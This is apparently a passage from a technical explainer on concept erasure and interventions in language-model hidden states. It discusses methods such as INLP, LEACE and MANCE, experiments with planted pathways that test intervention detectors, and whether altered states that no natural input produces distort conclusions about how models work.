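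- **Sparse autoencoders** replace a hidden state with a reconstruction from learned features. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from one layer of the same model with natural states.
- **Learned subspace swaps** replace part of a hidden state with the same part from another input. They used 1,000 altered states from a model in the Llama family.

For all three, the earth mover's distance between altered and natural states was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues also used most of the other measures described above, along with an estimate of the natural density. They stress that the results show only that the altered states differ from natural ones, not that the methods are invalid.

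They also prove that swapping individual coordinates between natural states must eventually produce unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a shape such as a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, in a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The proof doesn't apply to erasure, because setting a coordinate to zero keeps every point of this disc inside it. It would, however, move most points of a ring off the ring.

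Grant and colleagues' baseline would also need some adjustment for erasure. For each altered state, they had a natural state that the intervention was supposed to imitate, such as the original vector that an autoencoder reconstructs. An erased hidden state has no such counterpart, unless ambiguous inputs like the sentence about sheep can provide one.

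## When unnatural hidden states undermine the conclusion

An erased hidden state can lie far from every natural one and still do no harm, because later layers may ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call this divergence harmless, and distinguish it from pernicious divergence, which triggers pathways that natural inputs don't use.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*. Adding a vector *v* makes no difference if *Wv* = 0, because

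*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*

For example, *W* = (1, −1) maps the hidden state (3, 1) to 3 − 1 = 2. Adding *v* = (5, 5) moves the hidden state to (8, 6), which may be far from any natural one, but the output is still 8 − 6 = 2. Grant and colleagues extend the condition to nonlinear layers, where they count a change as harmless if the output stays the same for every hidden state under study.

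A change of this kind can't explain a drop in accuracy, since a drop means that later layers responded to the erasure. The worry is that they responded to an unusual hidden state rather than to the loss of the concept. Take the earlier example of two clusters, with every noun at −3 and every verb at 3 along one direction. Suppose that three later units process this value, *x*, as follows:

- The first outputs *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise.
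- The second outputs −*x* if that is positive and 0 otherwise.
- The third, one layer later, subtracts both outputs from 1. It outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

For nouns and verbs alike, the first two outputs add up to 3, so the third unit computes −2 and outputs 0. Erasing the concept sets *x* to 0, so the third unit outputs 1. If the rest of the network lowers the correct word's score whenever this unit is active, erasure reduces accuracy. Yet the model treats nouns and verbs the same way if nothing else uses the first two units. Removing one random direction would leave *x* close to −3 or 3 and the third unit inactive, so part of speech would pass the random-direction control.

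The effect needs two layers, because a single unit of this type that is inactive at both −3 and 3 is also inactive at 0. Its input changes linearly between those points. In the main BERT experiments, only the output layer comes after the erasure. If that layer only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, as Elazar and colleagues describe it, it has no units that could produce the effect. The risk is greater when researchers erase a concept at an earlier layer or at every layer.

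Grant and colleagues built an example with two classes, A and B, each with two natural states. Adding the difference between the class means changes the network's answer from B to A, but in one of the two cases only through a unit that is inactive for every natural state. When they moved the altered state to the nearest average of class-A states, the answer no longer changed, and they took this to confirm that the divergence had caused the effect. But that average is the midpoint of the two class-A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so averages of natural states can evidently behave unnaturally too.

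Altering a hidden state can have effects that appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered state produced the intended answer until an added context value passed 0.75, after which it produced a third class. Natural states produced that class only above 1.25. An erasure that leaves accuracy intact on one set of sentences may therefore reduce it on another.

Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. BERT's accuracy falls when INLP removes its directions for part of speech, and that remains true however unnatural the resulting states are. Unnatural states become a problem when researchers conclude from this drop that BERT relies on part of speech in ordinary text.

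### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which interventions work for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen created cases where they would know. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

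1. They picked a direction in a later layer and recorded the highest value that any benchmark prompt produced along it.
2. They added a pathway that becomes active only above that maximum and then pushes the model towards an answer. On the benchmark prompts it stays inactive, so the model's answers don't change. Each altered model had 24 such units.
3. They replaced or shifted a hidden state at an earlier layer to make the model give the other answer.
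4. They repeated the intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

In three of the four versions, the pathway drives individual units outside their natural range. In the fourth, it acts through 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural. The experiments covered a total of 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

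They then tested whether various measures could identify the wrong-mechanism successes. Each score below is an AUROC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

| Measure | Units outside their range | Units within their range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state, or to the local surface | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
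| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection onto nearby natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distances did worse than guessing in most cases. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change to the state change the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. Grant and colleagues' algorithm takes the part of an altered state that lies off the local surface, adds it to natural states and checks whether the output changes. The algorithm did better when units went outside their range, but poorly otherwise.

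The clamping test reruns the model while holding each neuron in later layers within the range seen in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of that answer's lead over the other disappears. Its scores in the first column are high partly because clamping switches off some planted units in almost the same way as the procedure that defines the correct label. When the planted units stayed within their range, clamping scored at most 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting first raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, except on the "he" or "she" task in Qwen, where no measure was reliable.

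Interventions trained to produce a particular answer were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained subspace swaps in models with the more visible pathways, 81 to 100 percent of the successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent.

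Liu and Chen also ran the clamping test on the original models. At most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. In a stricter experiment, they barred the trained swap from using the direction it would normally find and the main direction of variation. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on "is" or "are" did, and 10 of 71 on "he" or "she". Liu and Chen call these candidates because no planted pathway exists to confirm them. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about neurons that leave their range, because with planted pathways the same test caught 80 to 94 percent of out-of-range cases but at most 2.6 percent of in-range ones.

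### From swapping to erasing

None of these interventions erased anything, but of their results, the failure of the distances applies most directly to amnesic probing. Even if erased states lie further from natural ones than randomly projected states do, we can't tell from the distance whether accuracy fell because the concept was missing or because the altered state triggered an unusual pathway.

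The clamping test takes its ranges from natural runs that give the intended answer. Erasure has no intended answer, so researchers could instead use the ranges from all natural inputs and measure how much accuracy returns after both the erasure and its random control. A large recovery after erasure but not after the control would suggest that out-of-range activity caused part of the drop. A small recovery after erasure would be less informative, because the test often missed in-range pathways.

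The rates don't carry over to erasure. INLP, mean projection and LEACE choose directions without using the model's output, so they don't favour pathways that change it. Liu and Chen's planted units also respond to values above the natural maximum, whereas erasing a two-class concept tends to move values towards the middle. On the other hand, a successful swap can land among natural states of the other class, while erasure may leave a state in the gap between the two classes.

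### A loss worse than ignoring the context

In one experiment, the loss after erasure was too high for missing information to be the whole explanation. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of Pythia 6.9B, which raised its loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte. They also calculated that a predictor using only token frequencies, without any context, has a loss of 2.66 on the same text.

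A model that had no information about the context, but predicted as well as possible without it, would score 2.66. Missing information can therefore account for at most 2.02 of the 2.93 bits that Pythia 6.9B lost. At least 0.91 bits must come from later layers processing the altered states incorrectly and giving too much probability to the wrong tokens. The control does not reveal this problem, because removing random subspaces barely raised the loss.

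LEACE also raised the loss above the frequency baseline for Pythia 160M and 12B, but not for Pythia 1.4B or the three LLaMA models, whose baseline is 2.90. SAL raised it above the baseline for all seven models. A loss below the baseline doesn't rule out misreading, because these models still had most of the information about the context and might have used it better.

Later layers can misinterpret the altered hidden state even without a hidden pathway. For instance, erasing part-of-speech information might lead them to process a noun as a verb and assign high probability to the wrong continuation. The full increase in loss therefore doesn't measure how much part-of-speech information normally helps Pythia.

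### Random controls of equal displacement

One remedy is to move the hidden state equally far in a random direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this control for a direction that affects how often a model declines to answer. It found no systematic change in abstention as the random shift grew, though the control was a single generation run. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't explain the effect of the abstention direction.

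A control should also have some effect on the model, or its failure to change the behaviour means little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) checked for such an effect when it projected out a direction linked to a response pattern called derailing. Derailing fell from 21 to 9 cases in one set of 50 responses and from 23 to 5 in another. Projecting out a random direction left 19 and 23 cases, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 responses.

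Two edits that move a hidden state the same distance can still disrupt it by different amounts. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) weights a change by the average squared activations, so the same step counts as more disruptive along directions where activations are large. By this measure, moving along a random direction causes little disruption, and the control is too mild. Mahalanobis distance implies the opposite, because the same step is more unusual in a direction where natural states vary little. Neither measure accounts for the gap between two clusters of natural states.

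A closer control would erase another property whose values form two separate clusters but which the model doesn't use. Finding such a property requires the same kind of test that the control is supposed to support.

### Swapping, resampling and retraining

Swapping a concept's value avoids the gap. In the example with three units, moving a noun from −3 to 3 leaves the third unit inactive and the output unchanged, which correctly suggests that the model doesn't use the distinction. Canby and colleagues favour swapping for this reason, and AlterRep changed the target property far more completely than INLP erased it. But a swap can overshoot the other cluster, and Liu and Chen's results show that swaps can also trigger hidden pathways. Swapping tests whether changing singular to plural changes the verb, whereas erasure tests how well the model does without information about number.

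Resampling comes closer to erasure. It gives each word the concept component of another word, chosen at random from the whole text. In the example, every value is still −3 or 3 but no longer depends on the word's class, so a probe can't use it. Liu and Chen mention causal scrubbing, an existing method that resamples activations to keep them natural. The new value may still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the hidden state, for example when a noun receives a verb's value. Neither BERT study tried resampling.

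Retraining the later layers would let them adapt to the erased states. A retrained Pythia could at least learn to predict tokens by frequency, which should remove the excess over the baseline. But the experiment would then show what a model can learn to do without the concept, and the original model may still have relied on that concept.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Without retraining, the classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining it on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158. The retrained classifier had apparently learned to rely on other information related to gender.

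### Erasing along the natural surface

MANCE, short for manifold-aware concept erasure, tries to keep the states natural during the erasure itself. A manifold is a curved surface, possibly of many dimensions, and Avitan assumes that natural hidden states lie close to one. The method changes each hidden state in small steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and find the direction in which its prediction changes fastest.
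2. Find the nearest natural hidden states and the directions in which they vary most.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Move the hidden state along the result by at most a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight.

The tests covered 39 language settings and 80 image settings. Avitan trained new nonlinear probes on the erased states and compared their accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the most common class. In the language settings, with the accuracy loss on a second concept limited to one point, the probes averaged 19.1 points above this baseline after LEACE alone and 1.5 points after LEACE with MANCE. Adding MANCE to INLP reduced the average from 15.2 points to 1.8.

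The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the spread of the classes differs most. With a limit of three points, it brought the probes to within half a point of guessing in 32 of the 39 language settings. Obliviator, the best earlier method for nonlinear erasure, did so in 13. MANCE++ also did better on images when the second concept was strongly correlated with the first. It stayed within a one-point limit for 19 of 40 attributes, and Obliviator did so for 2.

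These results show that MANCE hides a concept from stronger probes while preserving other labelled information, but not that a model behaves naturally on the erased states, because Avitan evaluated them only with probes and never ran the rest of the model on them. Each step follows a local estimate of the surface, but 60 steps can still move the states off it. MANCE++ also begins with two projections that don't follow the surface.

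If nouns and verbs form separate clusters, no natural hidden state lies between them. An eraser can then hide the class and keep the states natural only by mixing the two groups, for instance by moving some nouns into the verb cluster. That would make erasure much like resampling.

### Whether erasure has to stay natural

The argument for ordinary erasure is that it tests whether a model needs a concept. Belrose and colleagues point out that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than the hidden states it comes from. Fully removing the concept from those states therefore prevents later layers from using it, and the model should do worse if it needs the concept. Elazar and colleagues compare this to an ablation test, in which researchers remove a component and observe the effect. Requiring hidden states to stay natural would rule out many such tests, including erasing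 part of speech, because hardly any English words lack one.

This argument works best when performance doesn't drop. Unnatural states usually add damage, so a model that still does well after a thorough erasure probably didn't need the concept at that point, at least on the sentences tested. A drop is weaker evidence. It shows that the unchanged network needs something about the original hidden states, but in the three-unit example it needed only a value away from zero.

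The opposing view is that a model's mechanism is what the model does with the hidden states its inputs produce. Its response to a state that no input can produce may then reveal something about its weights but not about how it normally works. Canby and colleagues doubt that a better eraser would solve this problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* also gives the opposing view some support. On tasks such as finding the day four days after Monday, moving hidden states along the natural curve made the answers pass smoothly through neighbouring days.

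Liu and Chen's results count against a simple version of this view. Successes through a planted pathway often lay closer to natural states than genuine successes did, so staying close to natural states doesn't guarantee a natural mechanism. The way later layers respond matters more, and it varies between experiments. Only the output layer follows BERT's final hidden state, and the errors there were mainly on determiners and other small word classes, as expected from losing part-of-speech information. When researchers erase a concept at every layer, each layer receives altered states and passes on its own response to them. In Pythia 6.9B, this produced worse predictions than ignoring the context.
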